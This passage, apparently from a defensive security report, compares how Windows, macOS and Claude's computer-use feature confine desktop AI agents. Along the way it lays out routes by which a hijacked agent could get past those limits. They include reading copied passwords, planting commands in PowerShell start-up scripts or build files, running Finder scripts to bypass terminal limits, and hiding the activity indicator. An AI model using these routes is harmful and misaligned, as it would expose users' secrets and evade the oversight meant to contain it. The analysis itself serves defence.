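Each Windows session contains one or more window stations, and each window station has a clipboard and one or more desktops. A desktop in this sense is an area that holds windows and menus. The virtual desktops that people switch between in Task View all belong to a single desktop in this sense, so moving an agent's window to another virtual desktop does not isolate it.

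In each session, only the window station WinSta0 can show windows to the user and take input from the keyboard and mouse. It normally includes a desktop called Default, where applications run, and one called Winlogon, which shows the login screen. Only one desktop receives input at a time. Windows collects keystrokes and clicks in a queue for the whole session, then passes each event to the program that owns the target window. For a keystroke, that is the window with keyboard focus.

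A program can send messages only to windows on its own desktop. The same limit applies to hooks, which are functions it installs to monitor events such as keystrokes. But all desktops in a window station share one clipboard. An agent on a second desktop in WinSta0 couldn't watch the user type a password, but it could read one that the user had just copied. If it ran under the user's account, it could usually also connect to the user's desktop.

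An agent that runs in a separate session under a separate account has its own window station, WinSta0, with its own clipboard and input queue. Its account has no right to open the user's window station. The two clipboards stay separate unless a program links them, as Remote Desktop does when it copies text between computers.

The Winlogon desktop also gives Windows a trusted path. By default, when a program asks for administrator rights, Windows dims the screen and shows the prompt on that desktop, where ordinary programs can't imitate the user's click. An agent therefore can't approve its own request the way Bolton's tool approved the Linux portal dialogs. Users can weaken this protection by having the prompt appear on the ordinary desktop.

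### User Interface Privilege Isolation

Windows Vista added some protection between programs on the same desktop. Windows assigns each process an integrity level, usually low, medium, high or system. User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) stops a process from sending synthetic input or most window messages to the windows of a process at a higher level, or from installing hooks on it.

When UIPI blocks synthetic keystrokes or clicks, `SendInput`, the standard Windows function for sending them, does not report that UIPI was the cause. An agent may find out only from its next screenshot that a click had no effect.

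UIPI helps little in the spreadsheet example, because most programs a user starts run at medium integrity. The browser's main window, the spreadsheet, the password manager, an ordinary terminal and the agent would all run at that level, and UIPI does not separate programs at the same level. It would stop the agent from typing into a terminal the user had opened as administrator, but the two levels still share the clipboard and the screen, so the agent could read what the terminal displayed.

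Windows lets an accessibility tool control windows at a higher integrity level if the tool requests this access, carries a trusted signature and sits in a protected folder such as Program Files. An agent packaged this way would have the same power.

### Agent workspace

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced agent workspace together with Copilot Actions, a computer-use agent. Windows Insiders, who test prerelease versions of Windows, started receiving both in November 2025. The agent has its own desktop and works under a separate standard account without administrator rights. The user can keep working, follow the agent's progress and take over at any time.

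Microsoft built the workspace on security boundaries that it promises to defend under its usual servicing criteria, which commits it to treating a serious escape as a security flaw. It is more cautious about the agent's view of the user's desktop, promising "limited" visibility without specifying what the agent can still see.

In the spreadsheet example, the agent would open its own copies of the browser and the spreadsheet program. The user's clicks could not redirect the agent's typing, and the agent could not paste a password that the user had copied. But the agent would lack the user's browser logins, because its account can't normally read the part of the user's profile where browsers keep them. If the revenue figure were behind a login, someone would have to log the agent in separately.

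The two accounts exchange work through files. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that turning the feature on initially gave the agent read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. From preview build 26100.7344, Windows asks for consent when an agent requests them. The user can choose a setting for each agent:

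- **Allow always** lets the agent open the folders whenever it needs them.
- **Ask every time** brings up a prompt for each request.
- **Never allow** refuses every request.

The setting covers all six folders together, so an agent that needs one spreadsheet can also read every other document and download. A powerbox would instead give the agent only the file the user picked. The setting also falls short of the principle on the same Microsoft page that agent privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound".

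An agent with access to Documents may also be able to run commands in the user's terminal. PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, looks for a start-up script in a folder inside Documents. An agent that can write to that folder could presumably add a command to the script, which would run with the user's permissions the next time the user opened PowerShell. By default, the PowerShell version built into Windows blocks scripts on personal computers, but developers often relax that setting.

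Only an administrator can turn the feature on, and it is then on for everyone who uses the computer. The agent can open any application installed for all users and any folder that all logged-in accounts can read. Because the preview treated the agent as a second user, Windows could warn someone who tried to shut down during an active Copilot Actions conversation that another person was still using the PC.

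### Session isolation in MXC

With MXC, a developer's program specifies a command and a policy for what the command can access. MXC then runs the command in a container that is supposed to enforce the policy. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's announcement of the October 2026 release, emphasises that the agent doesn't control the policy, so generated code can't grant itself more access. KDE's advance approval lacks this protection.

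One of MXC's containers is a whole Windows session. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes session isolation as separating the agent from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. It recommends this for long jobs that run alongside the user's work, and for automation that needs a desktop. Because the agent has its own account, Windows can also record whether the agent or the user took each action.

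Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, worked through the source code that Microsoft published in June. A session runs in these steps:

1. MXC registers the program that wants to start the agent.
2. Windows creates a new account for the agent.
3. MXC shares the folders that the developer requested with that account.
4. Windows starts the session.
5. MXC runs the command under the new account and relays its text input and output.
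6. MXC stops the session and removes the account.

The agent's account can't open the user's profile, personal registry settings or the secrets that Windows encrypts for that user. Holmwood could not establish what other rights the account had, because an unreleased Windows component assigned them.

Folder sharing was also cruder than the developers wanted, because Windows gives the agent access to everything below a shared folder. Sharing the top of a drive would expose the entire drive, so MXC silently drops requests for drive roots, the Windows directory and a few other top-level folders. In a code comment, the developers call this filter an "emergency mitigation" and list ways around it, including short file names and symbolic links. A developer would have to use these workarounds deliberately, but the agent's isolation still depends on someone choosing the shared folders carefully.

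The first release supported only non-interactive sessions. A non-interactive window station can't show windows to a user or receive input. An agent in such a session could run commands and edit files, but presumably couldn't look at a spreadsheet and click on a cell. Microsoft's own agent, Copilot Actions, already had a desktop in agent workspace where it could do this, before the toolkit offered one to other developers. In June, Microsoft classed session isolation as experimental and required a Windows Insider build to use it.

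Its status after the October release is unclear. Microsoft released MXC 1.0 on 7 October 2026 and declared the toolkit generally available. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) lists Windows sessions among the containers but does not make clear whether they are still experimental. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, dsebastien's notes on the release, also lists sessions as an alternative to the default container. Neither account mentions support for interactive sessions.

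According to *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026), Microsoft will "soon" let company administrators use Intune, its device-management service, to control MXC's process containers, which restrict a program inside the user's own session. For agents that need a full desktop, Microsoft also sells Windows 365 for Agents, which runs them on a PC in the cloud.

### Process isolation

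Process isolation is the default on Windows. Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* explains that the agent stays in the user's session while a policy restricts its access. Microsoft recommends this for coding agents, which run many short commands and need quick results. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, uses process isolation to restrict the code it generates and runs.

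The container restricts only what a developer puts in it. MXC can hold a single tool, the program that runs the agent's tools, or the entire agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes one pattern in which the agent runs in the user's session and only its tool calls and generated code can run in containers. A strict policy on that agent's shell commands does not restrict any screenshots it takes or clicks it makes through its own unrestricted process.

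In June, the policy had a `ui` part with fields for windows, the clipboard and synthetic input. demondelap1ace (2026), in *MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)*, lists their values:

| Field | Values | Default | Effect of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `disable` | true or false | true | The program can't use a graphical interface |
| `clipboard` | `none`, `read`, `write` or `all` | `none` | The program can neither read nor write the clipboard |
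| `injection` | true or false | false | The program can't send synthetic keystrokes or clicks |

These fields come from the preview, and MXC 1.0 may use different names. dsebastien's notes on the stable release confirm that policies still cover the clipboard, display and graphical access, but don't list the exact fields. At least one other part of the interface changed. In June, a JavaScript program blocked outgoing connections with `allowOutbound: false`, while CodeReport Global's example for version 1.0 sets the default for `egress` to `deny`.

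By default, the program starts without any of the four desktop powers, but a developer who wants to restore some of them has few choices. The `read` setting lets a program read the clipboard at any time, including just after the user copies a password, whereas EROS and the iPhone tie access to a paste. The `write` setting avoids that leak but lets the program plant a command for the user to paste, much as the attack on Atlas planted a link. None of the four clipboard values limits access to the moment when the user pastes or to a particular piece of text.

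### How the policy becomes a set of bits

MXC uses two Windows mechanisms to enforce the `ui` settings. If the policy disables the graphical interface, MXC has the kernel block the program's calls to win32k, the part of the kernel that handles windows, input and drawing. Holmwood notes that the block applies before any of the program's own code runs. The program can't create windows or use the ordinary Windows functions for reading the clipboard, capturing the screen or sending input.

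The other mechanism is a job object, which groups processes and applies the same limits to all of them. Its user interface limits are set by a single number in which each bit blocks one kind of access. Microsoft's *JOBOBJECT_BASIC_UI_RESTRICTIONS structure (winnt.h)* documents eight of these bits. For example, `0x1` blocks the use of windows that belong to programs outside the job, `0x2` blocks reading the clipboard and `0x4` blocks writing to it.

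Suppose a developer sets `clipboard` to `read`. The policy allows reading, so MXC leaves the 0x2 bit off and turns on 0x4 to block writing. If the policy also blocks outside windows, MXC turns on 0x1. The two bits combine as follows:

0x4 + 0x1 = 0x5, or 0100 + 0001 = 0101 in binary.

The other clipboard settings work in the same way:

| `clipboard` | What the bits block | Clipboard bits alone | With outside windows blocked |
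|---|---|---|---|
| `none` | Reading and writing | 0x6 | 0x7 |
| `read` | Writing | 0x4 | 0x5 |
| `write` | Reading | 0x2 | 0x3 |
| `all` | Nothing | 0x0 | 0x1 |

A real policy would usually set more bits than these, such as the documented ones that stop a program from switching desktops (0x40) or logging the user off (0x80). MXC also has a newer bit for input injection that Microsoft's page does not list.

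MXC creates the process in a suspended state, attaches the job object and then lets the process run, so the program cannot act before the limits apply. The source code includes a test program, `wxc-ui-probe`, that runs inside a container and checks that the forbidden actions fail.

Older versions of Windows don't recognise the injection bit and would reject a number that included it, so MXC removes the bit before applying the limits. A policy can therefore forbid synthetic input on a system where the job object does not block it. UIPI may still block the input, because the default container builds on AppContainer, the Windows sandbox for Store applications. AppContainer processes normally run at low integrity, so they can't send input to the user's medium-integrity windows. demondelap1ace describes a wider enforcement problem in the preview, where MXC could accept some policies and silently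 fail to apply them.

Blocking outside windows also does much to protect the user's typing. With the 0x1 bit on, a program in the job can install hooks only on programs in the same job, so it can't use a hook to record a password typed elsewhere. Protection against screen capture is less certain, because none of the eight documented bits is described as covering it and the June `ui` fields had no setting for it. Petri reports that users can restrict an agent's screen capture but does not explain how Windows enforces this, so blocking all win32k calls is the clearer protection.

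A program outside the job can call `UserHandleGrantAccess` to let the job use a particular window that the 0x1 bit would otherwise block. This is close to the grant that the Linux portals lack, since it applies to one window and one group of processes. The June policy fields don't offer it, and it would not be enough to confine an agent's typing, because keystrokes from `SendInput` go to whichever window has focus. UIPI could also still block messages from a low-integrity process to the window it had been granted.

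### What developers and users give up

Some programs need win32k even if they never show a window. PowerShell is one of them, according to *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider*, the documentation for Crabbox, a tool that can run developers' commands inside MXC. Crabbox blocks graphical access by default, so PowerShell fails until the developer adds the option `--mxc-allow-windows-ui`.

The option is needed for more than PowerShell scripts. On Windows, npm, pnpm and yarn, which install packages and run tasks for JavaScript projects, start through small command files. Crabbox runs these files through PowerShell, so routine commands such as `npm test` also need the option. A coding agent that works on JavaScript would need it constantly, and a developer would probably leave it on. The clipboard and injection settings can then stay closed, but the kernel no longer blocks every call to win32k,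 which was the program's strongest protection.

Crabbox also found that MXC could report a container as available when it wasn't. On standard Windows 11 images from Microsoft Azure, MXC 0.6.1 detected its preferred form of process isolation, but Windows had disabled the features needed to run it. Crabbox therefore tests availability by starting a harmless sandbox instead of relying on MXC's report. MXC can fall back to an older method that changes the permissions on the user's files, but Crabbox turns this fallback off by default and warns against using it on a shared computer.

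Session isolation avoids the win32k problem because it separates the agent from the user by account and session, so it doesn't need to block graphics calls. But it makes moving work between the two harder. The agent can't paste the revenue figure into the user's open spreadsheet. Instead, the user has to save the spreadsheet in a shared folder, let the agent edit it there, and reopen it. If both have the file open, one may overwrite the other's changes or find the file locked.

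The shared folder also exposes more than the clipboard would, because the agent can read the whole spreadsheet and everything else stored there instead of one pasted number. A compromised agent could also return a spreadsheet with a harmful macro or a changed figure. Giving the agent a new folder with a copy of one file limits both problems but adds a step for the user.

Text output is a smaller risk in both modes. MXC returns a command's output to the program that started the command, and that program may display it in the user's terminal. Some terminals, including Windows Terminal, accept a hidden sequence of characters that puts text on the clipboard. If the program doesn't filter the output, contained code could use this sequence to put a command on the user's clipboard, even with `clipboard` set to `none`. The developer can prevent this by having the program remove control characters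 before it displays the output.

### The preview warning

In June, Microsoft warned in its introduction to the MXC source code that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently", and that some of the policies MXC generated were too permissive. The warning covered both session isolation and process isolation. Microsoft had promised to defend agent workspace's boundaries, although that product also relied on a separate account and session.

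According to dsebastien, the team removed the warning on 6 October 2026, the day before the stable release, but no container changed with the removal. The same notes recommend treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents. GitHub's documentation still describes Copilot's local sandbox, which uses MXC, as a lighter form of isolation. CodeReport Global also cautions that general availability is not a security certification.

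The stable version fixed some of the preview's problems. In June, a policy on Windows could not list forbidden files, but in the stable version it can. Developers can still turn off the sandbox by accident. An audit mode records what a trusted program uses and writes a policy from the result, but it removes the restrictions during that run. Microsoft's documentation tells developers never to use this mode with untrusted code.

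The size of MXC's code makes outside review difficult. In a Hacker News discussion that dsebastien summarises, one commenter counted about 350,000 lines of Rust, and another replied that at least half were comments or tests. Even half of that would be many times the size of the EROS window system, although MXC also supports Linux, macOS and several kinds of virtual machine. One commenter claimed to have escaped the sandbox but posted no evidence.

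### The four questions on Windows

The answers for process isolation below apply only to code inside the container, with the default `ui` settings from June.

| Question | Ordinary program in the user's session | Agent workspace | MXC session isolation | MXC process isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it read the keystrokes of the password? | Yes, unless the password window has a higher integrity level | No | No | No |
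| Can it see the password window? | Yes | Microsoft promises only "limited" visibility, but a separate session should hide it | No | No |
| Can it read the clipboard? | Yes | Only its own | Only its own, if the session has one | No |
| Can it get text into the user's terminal? | Yes, unless the terminal runs as administrator | Not directly, but it may be able to edit the start-up script in Documents | Not directly, but shared folders can carry scripts | Not directly, but writable folders can carry scripts |

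A coding agent shows why the last row matters even under process isolation. It changes project files that the user may later run from an ordinary terminal outside the container. Hidden instructions in a web page could lead the agent to add a command to the project's build script. The command would run with the user's full authority, even though the agent never typed or pasted anything into the terminal. Running the build in the same container would keep the command under the policy.

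## macOS permissions for apps that control other apps

Mac users decide which apps can control others by turning on permissions in System Settings. For years, a single permission called Accessibility let an app read and operate all the others, so users could do little to limit an AI agent's control. Apple divided that permission in macOS 27.3 so users can choose which apps an agent controls.

macOS 27.3 had not yet shipped on 8 December 2026. Apple gave developers a release candidate on 7 December, which becomes the final version if no more bugs turn up, according to MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026). The next day, Snell's *macOS 27.3 warnings* (2026) called the release imminent. Existing accounts of 27.3 are therefore based on test versions.

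### Four permissions

Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC) is the part of macOS that manages these permissions. As 9to5Mac describes it, TCC prompts users to allow, limit or deny an app's requests for sensitive data and for hardware such as the camera. Four of its permissions matter most for controlling other apps:

| Permission | What it lets an app do | Can the user limit it to certain apps? |
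|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Read and operate other apps' windows, and send keystrokes and clicks | Not before 27.3 |
| Screen Recording | Capture the screen, including other apps' windows | No |
| Input Monitoring | Receive what the user types in other apps | No |
| Automation | Send another app commands that its developer has made available | Yes, the user approves each pair of apps |

Automation suits the spreadsheet task well. An agent could get the open page's text from Safari, then tell Numbers, Apple's spreadsheet program, to put the figure in cell B2. It would need two approvals and no screenshots, and keyboard focus would not matter. The two approvals are close to the two references the agent would hold in a strict capability design, but each covers a whole app instead of one page or cell.

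Automation lets an agent do much more through some apps than others. Terminal has an Automation command that runs any shell command, but many other apps offer few commands or none. Agents that have to work with any app therefore usually rely on Accessibility and Screen Recording.

The Screen Recording permission covers every window, but Apple also provides a system window picker that works like a powerbox for the screen. The user selects a window in the picker, and the app receives images of that window without needing the permission.

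### How macOS ties a permission to an app

When a user approves an app, macOS stores the app's identifier and a description of its code signature, which normally identifies the developer. macOS checks the running program against that description, so an update from the same developer keeps the permission, but an altered copy or an impostor with the same name doesn't get it. macOS can therefore identify the requesting app more reliably than a Linux desktop can identify a program outside a sandbox. The signature can't show whose instructions an agent is following, since an agent hijacked by a web page is still the same signed app.

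macOS usually attributes a command-line program's requests to the app that started it, so a coding agent launched from Terminal can use Terminal's permissions. Someone who gave Terminal the Accessibility permission years ago for a small script may have given it to the agent as well.

macOS 27 closes off some of what such an agent could reach. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reports that the system now protects the data folders of certain apps that run outside Apple's sandbox. The author noticed the change when Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder, which is where the browser keeps its cookies.

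Apple also moved the database that holds the user's privacy settings, so apps with Full Disk Access, a permission to read nearly all the user's files, can no longer edit it. Before the move, an agent with that permission could have tried to grant itself other permissions, much as an agent on KDE could presumably enter its own ID.

The permission records don't always work properly. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes customers whose apps prompted for Automation permission but never appeared in the settings list. An undocumented Terminal command sometimes fixes such problems. When it fails, users may have to turn off one of the system's core protections and then re-enter every permission for every app, or even reinstall macOS. A user can't withdraw an agent's access in System Settings if the agent is missing from the list.

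### Password fields and the pasteboard

When the user clicks in a password field, the app normally turns on secure input. macOS then delivers keystrokes only to that app, and programs that monitor the keyboard receive nothing. Terminal offers the same protection through its Secure Keyboard Entry menu item. In the spreadsheet example, secure input should keep the typed password from the agent even if the agent has the Accessibility permission.

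Secure input works only if the app uses it, so a form that asks for a password in an ordinary text field has no such protection. Secure input also doesn't hide the window from screenshots, protect a copied password or stop a program from sending keystrokes elsewhere. It can interfere with text-expansion tools and other keyboard utilities, and a bug that leaves it on can stop those tools from working in any app.

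Mac apps could traditionally read the clipboard, which Apple calls the pasteboard, at any time without permission. In 2025, macOS 15.4 gave developers a preview of alerts, like those on the iPhone, that appear when an app reads the clipboard without the user pasting. An app can still check what kind of data is there, such as a web link, without reading it. Users can set the permission to ask each time, always allow or always deny. A clipboard manager needs permanent permission because it has to read everything the user copies.

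These alerts can expose an agent that reads the pasteboard in the background, but an agent that controls other apps can avoid them by pasting into the spreadsheet. Maccy, an open-source clipboard manager, pastes by simulating Command+V. Its developer, quoted in Tsai's *System & App Protection Override* (2026), explained that Maccy needs Accessibility permission only for this, because macOS gives apps no other way to paste for the user. The alerts also don't restrict writing to the pasteboard, so they would not stop an attack like the one on Atlas.

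### Why Accessibility covered so much

A screen reader has to read aloud the contents of any window the user opens, and a voice-control tool has to press any button the user names. Nobody can list in advance every app these tools will need to work with, so Apple's accessibility interface presents each app as a tree of elements, such as a button labelled "Save" or a text field with its contents. An app with Accessibility permission can read the tree, press buttons and change text in every app on the Mac, including those installed later.

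Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* warns that people who grant this access also give the app their contacts, calendar and other information.

AI agents came to rely on the same interface because labelled buttons and readable text are easier for a model to work with than pixels, and because the interface reaches many apps that have no Automation commands. But developers with much smaller needs had to ask for the same permission, since users had no way to approve anything narrower. Maccy needed it only to press one key combination, and a company in the developer-forum thread *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent* wanted only to read the title of the active window.

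Employers could once give an app the Accessibility permission without asking the employee, by installing a configuration profile on a company Mac. In the thread *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, an Apple engineer quotes documentation that lists this method as deprecated in macOS 26.2 and removed in 27.0. Employers can now only propose the permission, through a prompt that, according to Apple, names the organisation and the app and gives the organisation's reason. If the employee selects "Not Now", the usual prompts appear one by one.

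Developers of security software objected that employees could refuse a tool their employer required. They also pointed out that a background program with no windows has no natural moment to show a prompt. An Apple engineer replied to one developer, "We really want the user to be in control here."

The test versions of macOS 27 did not apply the new rule consistently. One developer found that the system accepted an old profile and then silently ignored its Accessibility setting. Another found that the profile still worked on a freshly erased Mac, but if the user switched the permission off and on again, the app appeared to have access when it did not. In later tests, profiles could grant the permission, but users could normally turn it off.

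### One setting becomes two

Apple first renamed the Accessibility setting in System Settings to "Device Control and Data Access". In August 2026, dmccluskey (2026) reported new prompts with this name in *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control*. According to Apple's description of the setting in macOS 27.2, quoted by Hackett (2026) in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, an app with this access could record the screen, monitor the keyboard, control any other app, read email and edit contacts. The new name gave users a better idea of the risk, but they still had to grant or refuse all of this access at once.

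AI agents were one reason for the next change. Apple had warned that some developers used Full Disk Access in ways that could expose messages, email and browsing history without users fully understanding the risk. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Apple expected more autonomous agents to make this worse.

On 16 November 2026 Apple released the second beta of macOS 27.3, which split Device Control and Data Access into two settings:

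- **Accessibility** is now meant for assistive technology, such as screen readers and voice-control tools.
- **System & App Protection Override** is for other apps that control the Mac, including AI agents and automation utilities.

Under the second setting, the user no longer has to give an agent control of everything. The user can click "Choose Apps" and select the apps the agent may control, for example Mail but not Messages. The user can also require the agent to ask every time it needs access, and a menu bar indicator shows when it is controlling another app.

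A user who wants to give the agent control of the whole Mac clicks "Override System Protections" instead. This opens a large dialog with a red OK button for each kind of access. The developer Wojciech Kulik, whom Tsai quotes, counted nine clicks in all. The dialog makes it much harder to grant full control by accident, though a determined user can click every button without reading the dialog.

Permissions that users granted before the update, including those they gave agents under 27.2, stay in force unless users change them. The people who adopted agents earliest may therefore never see the new choices.

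Apple also lets developers of assistive tools request an entitlement, a right that Apple grants to a particular app. New installations of an app with this entitlement keep the simpler approval process. Pogorelec reports that, for now, apps Apple already knows keep this process without an entitlement.

### Confusing labels and indirect access

Tsai found the new labels hard to follow. Apple had not separated reading from control, although the name "Device Control and Data Access" had suggested that it might. Apple still stated on the Accessibility page that apps there could "control apps as if they were you". The Automation page also used "control", but for a different kind of access. Apple's notice described choosing the requesting app from a list, but Tsai found no such list and had to add the app by hand.

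The dialog for full control also made it look as if the user was granting Full Disk Access. According to Apple's support page, an app with full control can read, change, delete and export all the user's data. Tsai's tests suggested that the override did not include Full Disk Access, but that an app could reach some of the same data by controlling other apps. For example, an agent that can't open Mail's files can still open Mail and read the messages on the screen. A user who refuses Full Disk Access could wrongly think their email is safe from the agent.

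Choosing individual apps reduces this problem, but the agent can still use anything those apps can access. In the spreadsheet example, the user would select the browser and the spreadsheet program. If the browser is logged in to the user's email, hidden instructions on the web page could direct the agent to open it. The agent could presumably also read other documents through the spreadsheet program's Open dialog, since macOS treats a choice in that dialog as the user's own.

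The user's choice of apps sets a limit that the Linux portals lack. If the user leaves Terminal off the list, the agent should not be able to operate it. It is less clear what happens to a keystroke that the agent sends just as the user clicks on Terminal. The setting covers only control of other apps, so an agent that can run shell commands itself can do damage without Terminal.

Limiting which apps a utility can control makes little difference for some utilities, such as Maccy, which has to paste into whatever app the user is working in. Maccy needs a limit on its actions instead, with permission only to press Command+V. Kulik complained that developers still can't request a permission that narrow.

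Tsai raised similar objections to Full Disk Access. In the second beta, an app couldn't specify which folders it needed or check which ones the user had allowed. Users had to follow written instructions to choose the right folders. Tsai also wanted read-only access, so that an app could use data without being able to damage it.

Apple addressed one of these complaints in a later beta by adding Private Folders, which lets an app request access to particular sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). An agent that needs one spreadsheet still gets access to the whole folder, but it no longer has to request access to the entire disk.

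### A warning that never goes away

The menu-bar indicator has drawn more complaints than the choice of apps. It shows how many apps have recently used the override, and clicking it shows what each one did and when. Gruber (2026), in *MacOS 27.3’s Live Activity Indicator for ‘System & App Protection Override’*, supports the new dialogs, arguing that exceptional access deserves an exceptional interface. But the indicator never disappeared for Gruber, who runs several utilities that use the override constantly. On a new MacBook Pro, it sat in the middle of the menu bar with a count of ten.

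If an agent began controlling an app without its user's permission, the number might change from ten to eleven. Gruber warned in November that a permanent indicator would make such activity easier to miss. This is the same problem as permission fatigue, except that the user ignores a notice instead of approving a request.

In the release candidate, Apple added a switch that turns off the indicator for a particular app. Changing it requires an administrator to authenticate, which should prevent an agent from hiding its own activity. Apple also blocked the Terminal commands that testers had used to remove the indicator and that an agent able to run commands could have used too.

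The switch only partly solves the problem. If a user turns off the indicator for four trusted utilities and a fifth app then uses the override, the indicator returns with a count of five and lists all five apps, without marking the one that triggered it. Apps also stay on the list after the user quits them, for about an hour by Gruber's estimate. That helps users notice brief access but makes the list longer.

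Snell thinks Apple has a pattern of introducing excessive alerts on the Mac and later toning them down. Snell supports the aim of protecting users but thinks it is a mistake to impose a hostile interface on them.

### Assistive tools and automation

With the split, most users of established assistive tools should not see the new dialogs. Someone who installs a recognised screen reader only has to allow or refuse access. If allowed, the screen reader can still work in every app, since limiting it to a few would defeat its purpose.

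The harder cases are tools that Apple does not classify as assistive. A person with limited hand movement might depend on a general automation utility, or on an AI agent that operates apps from spoken instructions. If the tool lacks an entitlement, that person could need nine clicks and a password to give it permission. Apple's built-in Voice Control can help with the setup, but it may not suit everyone who needs another tool. The developers and writers whom Tsai quotes mostly discuss utilities, so there is little direct evidence yet of how the change affects disabled people.

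Developers of ordinary utilities have to explain a longer approval process to users and make their apps work with whichever permissions the user grants. Matt Ronge complained that the approval dialog makes remote-desktop apps look like malware, although Apple seems to have aimed it at AI agents.

Nick Heer gives the example of Unclack, a small app that mutes the microphone while the user types. Unclack has to monitor the keyboard constantly, and macOS has no good technical way to distinguish that from keylogging. Heer also expects Apple's Siri won't have to go through the same permission process, which would give it an advantage over competing agents.

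Peter Steinberger builds iPhone apps on a Mac with no personal data on it, and objects that permission alerts still prevent an agent from working there unattended. The alerts do little for someone who has already isolated the agent from their data.

Other writers welcomed the change. Hackett called it a solid balance, and Viticci (2026) titled an article *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*. Both were writing in November, just after the second beta appeared.

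### Before and after the split

The table compares the old setting in 27.2 with the two choices in 27.3. The middle column applies if the user has selected only the browser and the spreadsheet program and macOS enforces the limit as Apple describes.

| Question | 27.2, Device Control and Data Access | 27.3, two chosen apps | 27.3, full override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent read the keystrokes of the password? | No, if the field uses secure input; it can read other typing | No | No, if the field uses secure input; it can read other typing |
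| Can it see the password window? | Yes, though the password probably shows as dots | No, unless it also has Screen Recording | Yes, though the password probably shows as dots |
| Can it read the clipboard? | Yes | Yes, by pasting into the spreadsheet | Yes |
| Can it get text into the terminal? | Yes | Not by operating Terminal | Yes |

Limiting the agent to the browser and the spreadsheet thus stops it from seeing the password window or controlling the terminal, but doesn't change its access to the clipboard. An agent that works from screenshots may also need the Screen Recording permission. If the user grants it for the whole display, the agent can see the password window again, even though it can control only those two apps.

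## Claude and Codex on the user's own desktop

Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini can operate apps on the Mac where the user is working. Claude and Codex need the macOS permissions for controlling other apps and recording the screen. Until macOS 27.3, those permissions gave an agent access to every app at once, so the companies added narrower limits. Each product asks the user which apps the agent may use. The user therefore relies mainly on the agent's maker, not on Apple, to keep the agent out of a password manager or a terminal.

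Claude also works on Windows, where the product's own limits matter even more. According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, Windows users only have to turn on computer use in the Claude Desktop app, while Mac users must also grant the two system permissions.

Claude Code and Cowork share Anthropic's computer use feature, which Anthropic still describes as a preview or beta in both products. Claude Code is a coding agent that people run from a terminal or in the Claude Desktop app. Cowork, in the same app, handles other office work.

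### The screen as a last resort

Claude tries more precise tools before it uses the screen. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, which covers the terminal version of Claude Code, lists the order as a connector to the service, a shell command, a browser extension, and finally the screen.

In the spreadsheet example, Claude would probably read the revenue figure through a browser tool. If the spreadsheet is on Google Drive or Microsoft 365, a connector may be able to fill in the cell. Claude would need the screen only for a desktop program it couldn't reach any other way. Each route has its own permissions, and the app approvals described below apply only to screen use.

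### Approving an app

If the spreadsheet is open in Numbers and the user runs Claude Code from a terminal, approval works like this:

1. The user turns on computer use, which is off by default. It then stays on for that project.
2. The first time Claude tries to use the computer, the user grants the two macOS permissions.
3. When Claude needs Numbers, a prompt appears in the terminal. It names the app, lists any extra permissions, such as clipboard access, and gives the number of other apps that Claude Code will hide.
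4. The user chooses "Allow for this session" or "Deny".
5. Claude Code hides the other apps, and Claude begins to click and type.
6. When Claude finishes its turn, Claude Code brings the hidden apps back.

The approval lasts until the session ends, so someone who keeps one session open all day has approved Numbers for every later task in it. Approvals expire after 30 minutes in sessions started by Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks from a phone. Anthropic gives no reason for the shorter limit, but it makes sense when the user may not be watching the screen.

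Because clipboard access is listed separately, the user can see that Claude is requesting access to more than the app. But Anthropic's description doesn't make clear whether the permission covers reading, writing or both, or whether Claude can still press Command+V in Numbers without it. If Claude can, denying the permission would not keep a copied password from it.

### Three levels of control

An approval gives Claude one of three levels of control. Anthropic sets the level by type of app, and users can't change it. The last column is inference.

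| Level | What Claude can do | Apps | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| View only | See the app in screenshots | Browsers, trading platforms | Hidden instructions on a web page still reach Claude |
| Click only | Click and scroll, but not type or use keyboard shortcuts | Terminals, code editors | A click could choose Paste from a menu or press a Run button |
| Full control | Click, type, drag and use keyboard shortcuts | Everything else | Claude could misuse anything the app can do |

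Anthropic presents the first two levels as a way to steer Claude towards its dedicated tools, but they also hinder ClickFix attacks like the one Rehberger tested. Claude can't use screen control to click the button on the web page, and it can't type into the terminal or press Return there.

Clicking alone can still be dangerous. Terminal has a Paste command in its Edit menu, and a code editor may run a program when someone clicks a button. Anthropic doesn't specify whether Claude Code blocks such clicks. Claude Code's approval prompt warns that access to a terminal or code editor is "equivalent to shell access", so it's probably safer to assume that it doesn't block them.

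The prompt for Finder, the Mac's file manager, also warns that it can read or write any file, and the prompt for System Settings warns that it can change system settings. Claude Code blocks neither app, and both appear to fall under full control. Finder could also offer a way around the limit on terminals. Opening a `.command` script on a Mac normally runs it in Terminal, so an agent with access to Finder could presumably run one by double-clicking it, without typing anything into Terminal.

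Claude often doesn't need the user's terminal, because Claude Code gives it a separate tool for shell commands. In Manual mode, Claude asks before running a command. In Auto mode, background checks replace most of these prompts, and Bypass permissions removes nearly all of them. Anthropic recommends Bypass permissions only in isolated containers or virtual machines. The click-only rule keeps Claude from typing into the user's terminal but does not determine which commands Claude can run.

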